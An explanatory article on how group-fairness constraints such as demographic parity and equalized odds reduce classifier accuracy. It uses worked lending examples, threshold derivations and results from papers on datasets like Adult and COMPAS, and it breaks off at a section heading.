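# The accuracy cost of group-fairness constraints in binary classification

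## Group-fairness constraints and the meaning of accuracy cost

A binary classifier assigns each case to one of two classes. It might predict whether a loan applicant will repay, whether a defendant will be rearrested, or whether a patient will need a lot of medical care. A group-fairness constraint requires some statistic of the classifier's decisions, such as the share of people it approves, to be equal or nearly equal for women and men, for Black and white people, or for other groups defined by a protected attribute. The most accurate classifier rarely meets such a requirement, so imposing one usually reduces the share of correct predictions. The accuracy cost is the size of that reduction. Published figures range from no measurable loss to more than ten percentage points, partly because researchers measured different things and compared them with different baselines.

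*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) dates the debate behind group-fairness constraints, over unequal error rates, to the 1950s. Research on it grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a score that US courts use to judge the risk of reoffending.

### A lender with 1,000 applicants

A lender must approve or refuse 1,000 loan applications. A model uses each applicant's income, debts and payment history to compute a score, which estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, say 0.5. Repayment is the positive label and approval is the positive decision. Each combination of label and decision is one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. The counts below are hypothetical and include whether refused applicants would have repaid,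 which a real lender cannot observe.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Approved, would repay (true positives, TP) | 432 | 180 | 612 |
| Approved, would default (false positives, FP) | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives, FN) | 48 | 60 | 108 |
| Refused, would default (true negatives, TN) | 72 | 128 | 200 |
| Base rate | 80% | 60% | 72% |
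| Selection rate | 80% | 53% | 69.2% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 75% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 20% | 28.6% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, which here means that they would repay. The selection rate is the share of the group that the classifier labels positive. The two rates can be equal even when the classifier makes mistakes about individuals. In group A both are 80%, yet the lender turns away 48 people who would have repaid and lends to 48 who will not. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of people who would default that get one.

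### Five measures of performance

All five of the usual measures come from the last column of counts.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 812 / 1,000 = 81.2% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 612 / 692 = 88.4% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 612 / 720 = 85.0% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (predicted positives + actual positives) | 1,224 / (692 + 720) = 86.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the true positive and true negative rates | (85.0% + 71.4%) / 2 = 78.2% |

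Precision is the share of approvals that turn out well. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is calculated without true negatives. If the lender correctly refused another thousand applications, its accuracy would rise but its F1 score would not change. Balanced accuracy gives the two true classes equal weight, whatever their sizes.

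These differences matter most when one label is rare. Suppose that 100 cases in 1,000 are positive and a classifier labels every case negative. Its accuracy is 90%. It has no true positives, so its recall is 0, its precision is undefined (0/0), and its F1 score is 0 / (0 + 100) = 0. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore reports eleven performance measures rather than accuracy alone.

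Classifiers that make the same decision about everyone do occur in practice. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) fitted a standard logistic regression to Taiwanese credit-card records, and the model predicted that nobody would default. Its accuracy was 78.2% and its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%. Because everyone received the same decision, the model also treated women and men identically by every group-fairness measure in the survey that depends on the final decisions.

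### Three fairness criteria

Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the classifier's decision and G for group membership, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Three rates for a group g are enough to state the criteria:

- selection rate: SR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g)
- true positive rate: TPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)
- false positive rate: FPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g)

Each criterion limits the gap in rates between two groups, a and b, to at most r, called the slack. When r = 0, the rates must be equal.

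| Criterion | Condition | Gap in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | abs(SR(a) − SR(b)) ≤ r | 27 points |
| Equal opportunity | abs(TPR(a) − TPR(b)) ≤ r | 15 points |
| Equalized odds | the larger of abs(TPR(a) − TPR(b)) and abs(FPR(a) − FPR(b)) ≤ r | 20 points |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, ignores the true labels, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan. Le Quy and colleagues consider this its main drawback and describe the measure as the statistical counterpart of the US legal doctrine of disparate impact. Equal opportunity applies only to people whose true label is positive, so applicants who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in either group. Equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced in 2016, extends the same condition to people who would default.

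Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ. A group's selection rate equals TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate), so if two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, in which case the decision carries no information about the label. In Le Quy and colleagues' results, the model made no errors on a small set of job-promotion records, so its equalized-odds gap was zero, but its selection rates still differed by 17 percentage points between racial groups.

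Papers differ in how they compute the gaps. For equalized odds, Cruz and Hardt take the larger of the two differences, as in the table above. Le Quy and colleagues add the differences, which gives a scale from 0 to 2, and Chen and colleagues average them. The equalized-odds gap in the loan example is therefore 20, 35 or 17.5 points, respectively. Some authors use the ratio of selection rates instead of the difference and look for a value of at least 0.8, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines. The lender's ratio is 53 / 80, or 0.66. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, treats a difference in selection rates under 0.1 as broadly acceptable, and calls this a research convention with no legal force.

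The number of groups also affects how strict a constraint is. With more than two groups, the condition has to hold for every pair, so the largest gap between any two groups determines whether a model satisfies it. On a US income-prediction task, Cruz and Hardt's most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap of 0.38 across four racial groups and 0.16 when they kept only the two largest groups. Meeting a slack of 0.1 therefore requires a much larger reduction in the gap with four groups than with two.

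### Accuracy cost and the fairness–accuracy frontier

The accuracy cost of a constrained classifier is the accuracy of the best unconstrained classifier minus the accuracy of the constrained one, in percentage points. Narla and most other experimenters instead measure the cost against a baseline model they trained, which may not be the best available.

Let F(r) be the highest accuracy that a classifier can reach when its gap is at most the slack r. The curve of F(r) against r is the fairness–accuracy frontier. It never falls as r grows, because a looser constraint rules out fewer classifiers, and it becomes flat once r reaches the gap of the best unconstrained classifier. If the lender's rule is the most accurate one available, a demographic-parity constraint with a slack of 27 points does not lower the highest achievable accuracy.

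Approving everybody satisfies all three criteria exactly and is correct for the 72% of applicants who would repay. So no criterion in the table can force the lender's accuracy below 72%, and the unavoidable loss is at most 81.2 − 72 = 9.2 percentage points. In general, the unavoidable loss from any of these constraints is at most the best classifier's accuracy minus the share of the more common label, though a poor method can lose more.

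This suggests splitting the cost in two. Write A* for the accuracy of the best unconstrained classifier and A(m) for the accuracy of the classifier that method m produces, with a gap of r:

A* − A(m) = [A* − F(r)] + [F(r) − A(m)]

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to the constraint itself, which no method can eliminate while the data and the set of permitted classifiers stay the same. The second is the additional, avoidable loss caused by the method.

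A method can lose more accuracy than another and still do less to reduce the gap between groups, as results in *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) show. The unconstrained model of US incomes had an accuracy of 81.7% and a gap of 17.7 points between the selection rates of white and Black people. Adjusting the thresholds separately for each group reduced the gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy to 79.2%, a loss of 2.5 points. A second method, which transformed the data before training, lowered accuracy by 3.0 points to 78.7% but reduced the gap by only 1.1 points, to 16.6.

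The constraint at that slack accounts for at most 0.2 points of the second loss of 3.0 points, and the method accounts for the rest. A decision-maker can always mix two classifiers by using one for a random share of cases and the other for the rest, which averages their accuracies and their differences in selection rates in proportion to those shares. Using the unconstrained model for about 94% of cases and the threshold-adjusted one for the other 6% would give a gap of 16.6 points and an accuracy of about 81.5%. Because classifiers can be mixed this way, the frontier never falls below a straight line between two attainable points, so closing the last few points of the gap loses at least as much accuracy per point as closing the first few.

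Researchers estimate the frontier from the best models they can find, so a better model may raise the whole curve. Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of their main datasets and traced the curve by varying the slack on the group thresholds of the most accurate one. No other model beat that curve by more than sampling error. The frontier does not have to be estimated when the true labels are known. For that case, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) finds that the best trade-offs between accuracy and the gap in selection rates lie on a line segment from the perfect classifier to the most accurate classifier with no gap. The frontier also depends on which classifiers are allowed, because attribute-aware classifiers, which can use group membership, have options that others lack.

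Some theoretical work uses a finer definition. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025), one prediction rule dominates another if its error is no higher in either group, the difference between the groups' errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly smaller. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the same three-way comparison but allows different losses for measuring fairness and accuracy. The three-way comparison distinguishes two classifiers with the same overall accuracy and the same gap when one places more of the errors on the smaller group. Most experiments report only overall accuracy and a gap, so the two-number frontier fits them.

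### The recurring datasets

A handful of public datasets supply most of the published measurements.

| Dataset | Cases | Positive label | Protected attribute | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census survey, 1994) | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | sex; also race, age | men 31%, women 11% |
| COMPAS (Broward County, Florida, 2013–14) | 7,214; 6,172 after cleaning | rearrest within two years | race; also sex | Black 52.3%, white 38.9% |
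| German Credit (1973–75) | 1,000 | good credit risk | sex; also age | men 72.3%, women 64.8% |
| Folktables (American Community Survey, 2018) | 0.6 to 3.2 million per task | five tasks, described below | race; also sex, age | varies by task |
| Law School (US, 1991) | 20,798 | passes the bar exam | race; also sex | white 92.1%, non-white 72.3% |
| MEPS (US medical survey, 2015) | 15,830 | high use of medical care | race | 17.2% overall |

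The group base rates come from Le Quy and colleagues' counts, and the overall rate for MEPS comes from Chen and colleagues. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have the high-income label, the widest ratio in the table, largely because of the $50,000 threshold. Ding and colleagues traced the file back to its census source and found that the threshold was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A classifier can therefore be accurate on both of these groups by predicting a low income for nearly everyone in them. A logistic regression with 85% accuracy overall reached 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women, so Adult does not show the usual concern, low accuracy for the disadvantaged group.

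Ding and colleagues built Folktables as a replacement. Its five tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, lived at the same address a year earlier, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The more common label makes up 56.3% to 73.6% of cases, depending on the task, so always guessing that label is much less accurate than on Law School, where about 89% of students pass.

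The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) follows households through repeated interviews. The usual task labels a person a high user if they made at least ten trips for medical care, as in *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness in machine learning* (2023). *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) notes that the positive rate differs between white and non-white respondents. A related label gives an idea of the size of the gap. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) found that 10.6% of white people and 6.8% of Black people in the 2014–15 cohort were in the top tenth of medical spending.

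Cruz and Hardt refused to use two of the older datasets because of serious defects. COMPAS has measurement bias and label leakage (some inputs reveal the label). German Credit is tiny and half a century old, and its coding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex reliably, so the table's split by sex is in doubt.

The same dataset name can also refer to different files. Narla's version of the Law School data has 18,692 rows, while Le Quy and colleagues' version has 20,798. *Reranking individuals* (2024) uses a version of COMPAS with 5,278 defendants, the number who are Black or white. Le Quy and colleagues treat rearrest as the positive outcome in COMPAS, while Chen and colleagues treat its absence as positive. Swapping the labels does not change accuracy, balanced accuracy, the demographic-parity gap or the equalized-odds gap. It does change precision, recall and F1, and equal opportunity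 then applies to defendants who are not rearrested instead of those who are.

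## Why equal selection rates cost accuracy

The most accurate classifier gives each person the more probable label, regardless of group. If a larger share of one group is more likely than not to be positive, the classifier selects that group at a higher rate. Demographic parity requires equal rates, so some people must receive the less probable label, which lowers the expected number of correct decisions. The total loss grows with the number of labels changed and with how far those people's probabilities of being positive are from 50%.

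### The price of a changed decision

The true score η of a case is the probability that it is positive given everything the classifier may use, including group membership. A positive decision is correct with probability η and a negative one with probability 1 − η. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore selects every case with η above 1/2, in every group. Reversing one of its decisions lowers the probability of being correct by |2η − 1|, the difference between η and 1 − η.

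Suppose that an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying a loan. Approval is the right decision 55% of the time and refusal 45% of the time, so refusing this applicant costs the lender 0.10 of a correct decision on average. Refusing an applicant with a 95% chance costs 0.90. At exactly 50% the lender loses nothing either way. Adding up these amounts gives the accuracy cost of the constraint:

accuracy cost = average over all cases of |2η − 1| × (1 if the constraint changes the decision, otherwise 0)

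*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) proves a formula of this kind for errors that carry different weights. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves the version for the plain error rate and calls the quantity the "price of fairness constraints". Its theorem also covers limits on true positive rates, false positive rates and group accuracy.

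Menon and Williamson call the unavoidable part of the accuracy cost, A* − F(r), the fairness frontier. They stress that this trade-off is inherent in the problem rather than the technique, which makes it a property of the data.

### How far each threshold moves

Let p₁ and p₀ be the population shares of groups 1 and 0, and suppose that the Bayes-optimal classifier selects group 1 at the higher rate. A decision-maker can equalize the rates by rejecting more people in group 1, accepting more in group 0, or both. Changing a decision loses the least accuracy when the person's score is nearest 1/2, so the threshold should rise in group 1 and fall in group 0.

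The size of each shift follows from comparing prices. Lowering group 1's selection rate by one percentage point changes the decision for 1% of that group, or p₁% of the population. If the threshold stands at T₁, each of those decisions costs 2T₁ − 1, so the step costs p₁(2T₁ − 1) points of accuracy. Raising group 0's selection rate by one point costs p₀(1 − 2T₀) points. If one step were cheaper than the other, the decision-maker could save accuracy by taking more of the cheap step and less of the expensive one. At the best solution the two prices are therefore equal. Call the common price t:

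p₁(2T₁ − 1) = p₀(1 − 2T₀) = t

Solving for the thresholds gives T₁ = 1/2 + t/(2p₁) and T₀ = 1/2 − t/(2p₀). A single formula covers both, with a equal to 1 or 0:

T_a = 1/2 + (2a − 1)t / (2p_a)

The number t is the accuracy lost per point of gap closed, measured as the last of the gap closes. It is 0 if the unconstrained gap is within the slack. Otherwise, t rises from 0 until the gap equals the slack. If group 0 starts with the higher selection rate, t is negative and the thresholds move the other way.

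Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the formula from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. Selecting a case changes expected accuracy by 2η − 1. It also changes the difference in selection rates, in proportion to 1/p₁ for a member of group 1 and to −1/p₀ for a member of group 0. The lemma implies that the best rule selects a case exactly when its gain in accuracy exceeds t times its effect on the difference:

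2η − 1 > t(2a − 1)/p_a

Rearranging this inequality gives the threshold T_a. The proof shows that no rule using the same information does better, so a pair of thresholds on the true scores is enough. If many cases score exactly at the threshold, the rule has to select a random fraction of them.

The derivation assumes that the classifier has access to group membership. Menon and Williamson showed that without that access, the best threshold for each person depends on the probability that they belong to each group.

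### Three cases with known scores

The formula lets you calculate the whole cost by hand when the true scores follow a simple pattern. In the three cases below, each group makes up half the population and the constraint requires exactly equal selection rates.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in group 1 | uniform on [0, 1] | uniform on [0, 1] | half at 1, half at 0 |
| Scores in group 0 | uniform on [0, 0.8] | uniform on [0, 0.5] | a quarter at 1, the rest at 0 |
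| Base rates | 50% and 40% | 50% and 25% | 50% and 25% |
| Gap before the constraint | 12.5 points | 50 points | 25 points |
| Thresholds after | 0.556 and 0.444 | 0.667 and 0.333 | random choice among equal scores |
| Selection rate after | 44.4% | 33.3% | anywhere from 25% to 50% |
| Accuracy before | 73.1% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Accuracy after | 72.8% | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy cost | 0.35 points | 4.2 points | 12.5 points |

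**Case 1.** The Bayes-optimal classifier selects half of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0, where the scores above 1/2 run from 0.5 to 0.8 (0.3/0.8 of the group). With groups of equal size, the constrained thresholds are 1/2 + t for group 1 and 1/2 − t for group 0, which give selection rates of 0.5 − t and (0.3 + t)/0.8. These rates are equal when t = 1/18, or about 0.056.

The constraint reverses the decision for everyone in group 1 with a score between 0.5 and 0.556, who make up 5.6% of the group. The expected loss of accuracy per reversal rises evenly from 0 at the old threshold to 0.111 at the new one and averages 0.056, so group 1 loses 5.6% × 0.056 = 0.31 points of accuracy. Group 0's scores span a shorter interval, so the same shift in the threshold reverses 6.9% of its decisions and lowers its accuracy by 0.39 points. The average of the two losses is 0.35 points.

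**Case 2.** No one in group 0 has a score above 1/2, so the Bayes-optimal classifier selects half of group 1 and none of group 0. After the shift, the selection rates are 0.5 − t for group 1 and 2t for group 0, which are equal when t = 1/6. The thresholds move to 2/3 for group 1 and 1/3 for group 0, and the classifier selects a third of each group. A lender following this rule would refuse applicants from group 1 who have a 60% chance of repaying and approve applicants from group 0 who have a 40% chance.

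The rule reverses 16.7% of decisions in group 1 and 33.3% in group 0. Each reversal reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.167 on average, so accuracy falls by 2.8 percentage points in group 1 and 5.6 in group 0, for an average of 4.2.

**Case 3.** The base rates are the same as in case 2, but the classifier now predicts every label with certainty. Without the constraint, it selects 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 0 and makes no mistakes. For any common selection rate q between 25% and 50%, it must reject a share 50% − q of group 1, all certain positives, and accept a share q − 25% of group 0, all certain negatives. These two error rates always add up to 25 percentage points, so the average error rate across the two groups is 12.5%.

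These costs are all measured in accuracy. The F1 cost of case 2 is different because the classifier with the highest F1 score does not generally use a threshold of 1/2.

### Why the cost grows with the square of the gap

In cases 1 and 2, changing the first decisions reduces accuracy very little because their scores are very close to 1/2. Moving a threshold twice as far reverses twice as many decisions and doubles the average accuracy lost per decision, so the total loss is four times as large.

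Let g be the amount by which the constraint reduces the gap, and let d₁ and d₀ be the densities of the two groups' scores near 1/2. A uniform distribution on [0, 1] has a density of 1, and one on [0, 0.5] has a density of 2. If the densities are constant between 1/2 and the new thresholds, the two shifts together close a gap of t(d₁/p₁ + d₀/p₀)/2. The price per point rises steadily from 0 to t, so the total cost is gt/2, which gives

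accuracy cost = g² / (d₁/p₁ + d₀/p₀)

For case 1 this is 0.125²/(2 + 2.5) = 0.0035, and for case 2 it is 0.5²/(2 + 4) = 0.042. The gap in case 2 is four times as wide, which alone would multiply the cost by 16. The cost is only 12 times as large because a small shift in the threshold changes the decisions for more of group 0 in case 2.

This is why allowing some slack preserves so much accuracy. In case 2, narrowing the gap from 50 points to 25 lowers accuracy by 1.0 point, and closing the remaining 25 lowers it by another 3.1. A lender allowed to keep a gap of 10 points would lose 2.7 points of accuracy instead of 4.2. For real scores, the formula is an approximation that works when the gap is modest and the densities change little near the threshold.

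As the constraint tightens, each further point cut from the gap in selection rates lowers accuracy by at least as much as the point before. The possibility of mixing classifiers already implies this, and Menon and Williamson proved it for a broad family of measures. They cautioned that their proof does not apply when the constraint limits the ratio of selection rates, as the 0.8 rule of thumb does, instead of the difference.

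### A small group lowers the total cost and bears most of it

Suppose group 0 in case 2 makes up 10% of the population instead of half, while the scores and the 50-point gap stay the same. Changing the decision for 1% of group 0 then affects 0.1% of the population, while the same change in group 1 affects 0.9%. Under the formula, group 0's threshold therefore moves nine times as far as group 1's.

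| | Group 0 is 50% of the population | Group 0 is 10% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| Threshold in group 1 | 0.667 | 0.526 |
| Threshold in group 0 | 0.333 | 0.263 |
| Common selection rate | 33.3% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy in group 1 | 75.0% to 72.2% | 75.0% to 74.9% |
| Accuracy in group 0 | 75.0% to 69.4% | 75.0% to 63.8% |
| Accuracy cost | 4.2 points | 1.2 points |

Overall accuracy now falls by 1.2 points instead of 4.2, but accuracy in the smaller group falls by 11.2 points, about twice as much as before. Nearly all of the new errors are approvals of people who will probably default. Being approved despite a low score may help someone who gets a job offer, but may not help someone who takes on a loan and defaults. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these outcomes. When a dataset has a small minority, a study that reports only overall accuracy will show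 a small loss even if predictions for that minority have become much worse.

### Certain labels make each change more expensive

The constraint changes decisions for 12.5% of the population in case 3, compared with 25% in case 2. But each change in case 3 lowers accuracy six times as much, because it replaces a decision that is certainly right with one that is certainly wrong. Every change in case 3 lowers accuracy by the same amount, so the total loss grows in proportion to the gap, not to its square.

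Menon and Williamson found the same contrast in a small constructed example. When a single input determined the label exactly, the frontier was straight wherever there was any loss, but it was curved when the probability of a positive label rose smoothly with the input.

Better information can therefore raise the accuracy cost without making anyone's predictions worse. If a lender moved from case 2 to case 3 by acquiring perfect records, its accuracy cost would rise from 4.2 to 12.5 points, while its accuracy under the constraint would rise from 70.8% to 87.5%. Two models that differ in accuracy can have different accuracy costs on the same population even if both use the best possible thresholds.

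Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound that case 3 meets exactly. For any classifier that satisfies demographic parity,

error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 0 ≥ difference in base rates

The proof starts from the fact that a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its selection rate. If 50% of a group is positive and the classifier selects 40%, it must reject positives who make up at least 10% of the group. When two groups share one selection rate, the distances from that rate to their base rates add up to at least the difference between the base rates. The two error rates therefore also add up to at least that difference, so at least one group has an error rate of half the difference or more. If the constraint allows a gap between the selection rates, the lower bound on the sum of the error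 rates shrinks by the size of that gap.

The bound weights both groups equally, regardless of size. When labels are certain, the loss in accuracy across the population is the smaller group's share multiplied by the difference in base rates. In case 3, if group 0 is 10% of the population, the loss is 2.5 percentage points. The most accurate classifier with equal selection rates then makes all its errors in group 0, whose accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

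The bound is much less informative when labels are uncertain. In case 2 the base rates differ by 25 points, but the two groups' error rates sum to 50 points even without a constraint. The unconstrained classifier already satisfies the bound, so the bound does not show that parity reduces accuracy. The same is true of Adult, where the base rates of men and women differ by 19.7 points and the error rates of Zhao and Gordon's unconstrained neural network for the two groups sum to 27.5 points.

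The accuracy lost to parity also need not exceed the smaller group's share of the population times the gap in selection rates. A decision-maker can close the gap by changing decisions only in the smaller group, and each change loses at most one correct decision. Case 3 reaches this limit. In Zhao and Gordon's Adult data, women make up 32.7% of people and the unconstrained network had a gap of 18.9 points, so an attribute-aware rule could equalise the network's selection rates while losing at most 6.2 points of accuracy.

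The same calculation helps identify accuracy losses caused by the training method. Zhao and Gordon trained their network alongside a second one that predicted a person's sex from the first network's internal features, and penalised the first network when those predictions succeeded. With a moderate penalty, the gap fell to 3.2 points and the overall error rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times stronger raised the error to 20.1% and reduced the gap only to 2.8 points. Changing decisions for a few women instead would have narrowed the gap by the same 0.4 points and raised the error by at most 0.13 points, so about 3.4 of the additional 3.5 points of error were avoidable.

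### The general result

The three cases have two groups, two labels and convenient scores. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives the minimum error under demographic parity for any number of groups and classes and any distribution of scores. This minimum is the solution to a Wasserstein-barycenter problem, which is about moving material over the shortest total distance.

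In each group, a case's score is the probability that it is positive. Labelling the case positive can be treated as moving its score to 1, and labelling it negative as moving its score to 0. The distance moved equals the probability that the label is wrong. For example, a score of 0.7 moves by 0.3 if the case is labelled positive and by 0.7 if it is labelled negative, which are the probabilities of error for those labels. The average distance moved is therefore the classifier's error rate.

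Without a constraint, the most accurate classifier rounds each person's probability of a positive label to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Demographic parity requires the same proportion of each group to end up at 1. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probabilities must move to turn one into the other. A barycenter is the distribution with the smallest total distance from the groups' original distributions, weighted by each group's share of the population. Here the barycenter can include only the values 0 and 1, so with two classes the problem reduces to choosing one number, the common selection rate.

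For case 2, with equal groups, the options look like this:

| Common selection rate | Accuracy in group 1 | Accuracy in group 0 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| 25% | 68.8% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| 33.3% | 72.2% | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.8% |

Each row satisfies parity exactly and selects the highest-scoring members of each group. Rejecting everybody lowers accuracy by 12.5 points, and raising group 0's rate to group 1's original rate lowers it by 6.3. The barycenter is the row with a rate of 33.3%, which matches the result of the threshold formula. Once the rate is fixed, the scores move the least in total when the highest go to 1 and the rest go to 0, which is the same as setting a separate threshold for each group.

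If the constraint allows some slack, the groups' selection rates may differ by that amount. If labels are certain, each example's probability of a positive label is 0 or 1, and the distance to the barycenter depends only on the base rates. Xian and colleagues' theorem then reduces to the result that Zhao and Gordon had established for two groups and two classes.

### From true scores to estimated scores

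The true scores are unknown in practice, so a method has to use estimates. Xian and colleagues showed that their procedure still equalises selection rates when applied to estimated scores, provided the distribution of those estimates in each group is known. With two classes, the resulting error exceeds the minimum by at most twice the average absolute error of the scores, so scores that are off by 0.02 on average could add up to 4 percentage points of error. If the scores are calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of cases with a score of 0.7 are positive, the procedure gives the best fair classifier that can be built from those scores alone.

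Limited data causes a further loss, because the thresholds themselves need estimating. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, proved that no method can avoid this loss in the worst case, although it can be small next to the error in the scores. It arises only when the slack is tight enough to move the thresholds away from 1/2. Their own method, which estimates the two thresholds and adds a small correction, matches the lower bound in how fast its error shrinks as the data grow. On Adult, over 1,000 repetitions, it gave these averages:

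| Permitted gap | Gap obtained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 13.5 points | 80.8% |
| 10 points | 9.6 points | 80.5% |
| 6 points | 5.4 points | 80.0% |
| 2 points | 1.3 points | 79.4% |
| 0 points | 0.8 points | 79.1% |

The method reduced the gap from 13.5 points to 0.8 and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Tightening the permitted gap from 14 points to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and tightening it from 6 to 2 lowered it by 0.6, so accuracy fell faster as the limit became stricter, as the theory predicts. Zhao and Gordon's unconstrained network was 84.3% accurate on Adult, well above every row in the table, so the table is better evidence of how accuracy changes as the gap narrows than of the highest accuracy achievable at each gap.

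### When equal selection rates cost nothing

Requiring equal selection rates does not reduce accuracy if at least one of the most accurate classifiers already has them. Xian and colleagues noted that this is the case whenever true scores have the same distribution in every group, because the same threshold then selects the same share of each group.

Equal selection rates cost no accuracy when the same share of each group has a score above 1/2, even if the groups' score distributions are very different. The examples below have two groups of equal size. The first is hypothetical, and the other two come from Xian and colleagues.

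| Scores in group 1 | Scores in group 0 | Base rates | Selection rates without a constraint | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | half at 0.6, half at 0.1 | 50% and 35% | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| all at 1 | all at 0.5 | 100% and 50% | 100% and any rate | 0 |
| a third at 1, the rest at 0 | all at 1/3 | 33.3% and 33.3% | 33.3% and 0% | 5.6 points |

In the first example, the base rates differ by 15 points, but the most accurate classifier selects half of each group. The groups differ mostly in how likely the selected people are to be positive, which demographic parity does not constrain.

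In the second example, each member of group 0 has a 50% chance of being a positive case, so selecting all of them is as accurate as selecting none. The classifier can therefore match group 1's selection rate of 100% without losing accuracy. A classifier that rejected everyone in group 0 would be equally accurate, but its selection rates for the two groups would differ by 100 percentage points.

In the third example, parity lowers accuracy even though the base rates are equal. The available data identify every positive case in group 1 but do not distinguish between members of group 0, each of whom has a one-in-three chance of being positive. The most accurate classifier selects the known positives in group 1 and nobody in group 0. The most accurate way to achieve parity is to also select a random third of group 0, which lowers that group's accuracy from 66.7% to 55.6% and overall accuracy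 from 83.3% to 77.8%. If labels were certain in both groups, equal base rates would guarantee that parity did not reduce accuracy. Here the entire loss comes from having better information about one group than the other. A lender could face the same situation if it held long credit histories for one group and almost none for another, even if both groups repaid their loans equally often.

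## Why equal error rates cost accuracy

Equalized odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. If a model predicts one group's labels less well than another's, changing thresholds cannot make the poorly predicted group match the other's rates, so the classifier can only equalize the rates by making more mistakes in the well-predicted group. The accuracy cost therefore depends on how well the model predicts each group, and it can be large even when base rates and selection rates are equal.

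### ROC curves and their convex hulls

Lowering a threshold produces more true positives and more false positives. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, with one point for each threshold. In case 2 of the previous section, group 1 had scores spread uniformly from 0 to 1. A threshold T then gives a true positive rate of 1 − T² and a false positive rate of (1 − T)².

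| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 64% |

A perfect classifier is at the top left corner of the plot, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%. Random decisions fall on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

A decision-maker can also reach points off the curve by mixing thresholds at random. Applying a threshold of 0.8 to a random half of the group and 0.2 to the other half averages the two thresholds' rates, giving 66% and 34%. The points such mixtures can reach form the convex hull of the curve, which contains the curve, the straight lines that bridge any dents in it, and everything between them and the diagonal.

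Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used these hulls to find the most accurate classifier with equalized odds. Each group can reach only the points in its own hull, and equalized odds puts all groups at the same point, so that point must lie where all the hulls overlap. At any given false positive rate, each hull has a highest true positive rate, and the best rate that all groups can share is the lowest of these.

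Giving groups the same error rates may require random decisions. If one group's ROC curve lies above another's, a single threshold cannot put the better-predicted group on the lower curve. The classifier instead uses two thresholds for that group, accepting everyone who scores above the higher one, rejecting everyone who scores below the lower one, and deciding at random for people in between.

When the scores are the true probabilities, this procedure is as accurate as any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, including those that use all of the original inputs. Estimated scores add some error, but Hardt and colleagues proved that the extra error is at most 2.8 percentage points if the true and false positive rates from the estimated scores are within 0.01 of those from the true probabilities at every threshold and in every group. Cruz and Hardt later compared this kind of post-processing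 with other methods on thousands of models.

### Two groups with equal base rates

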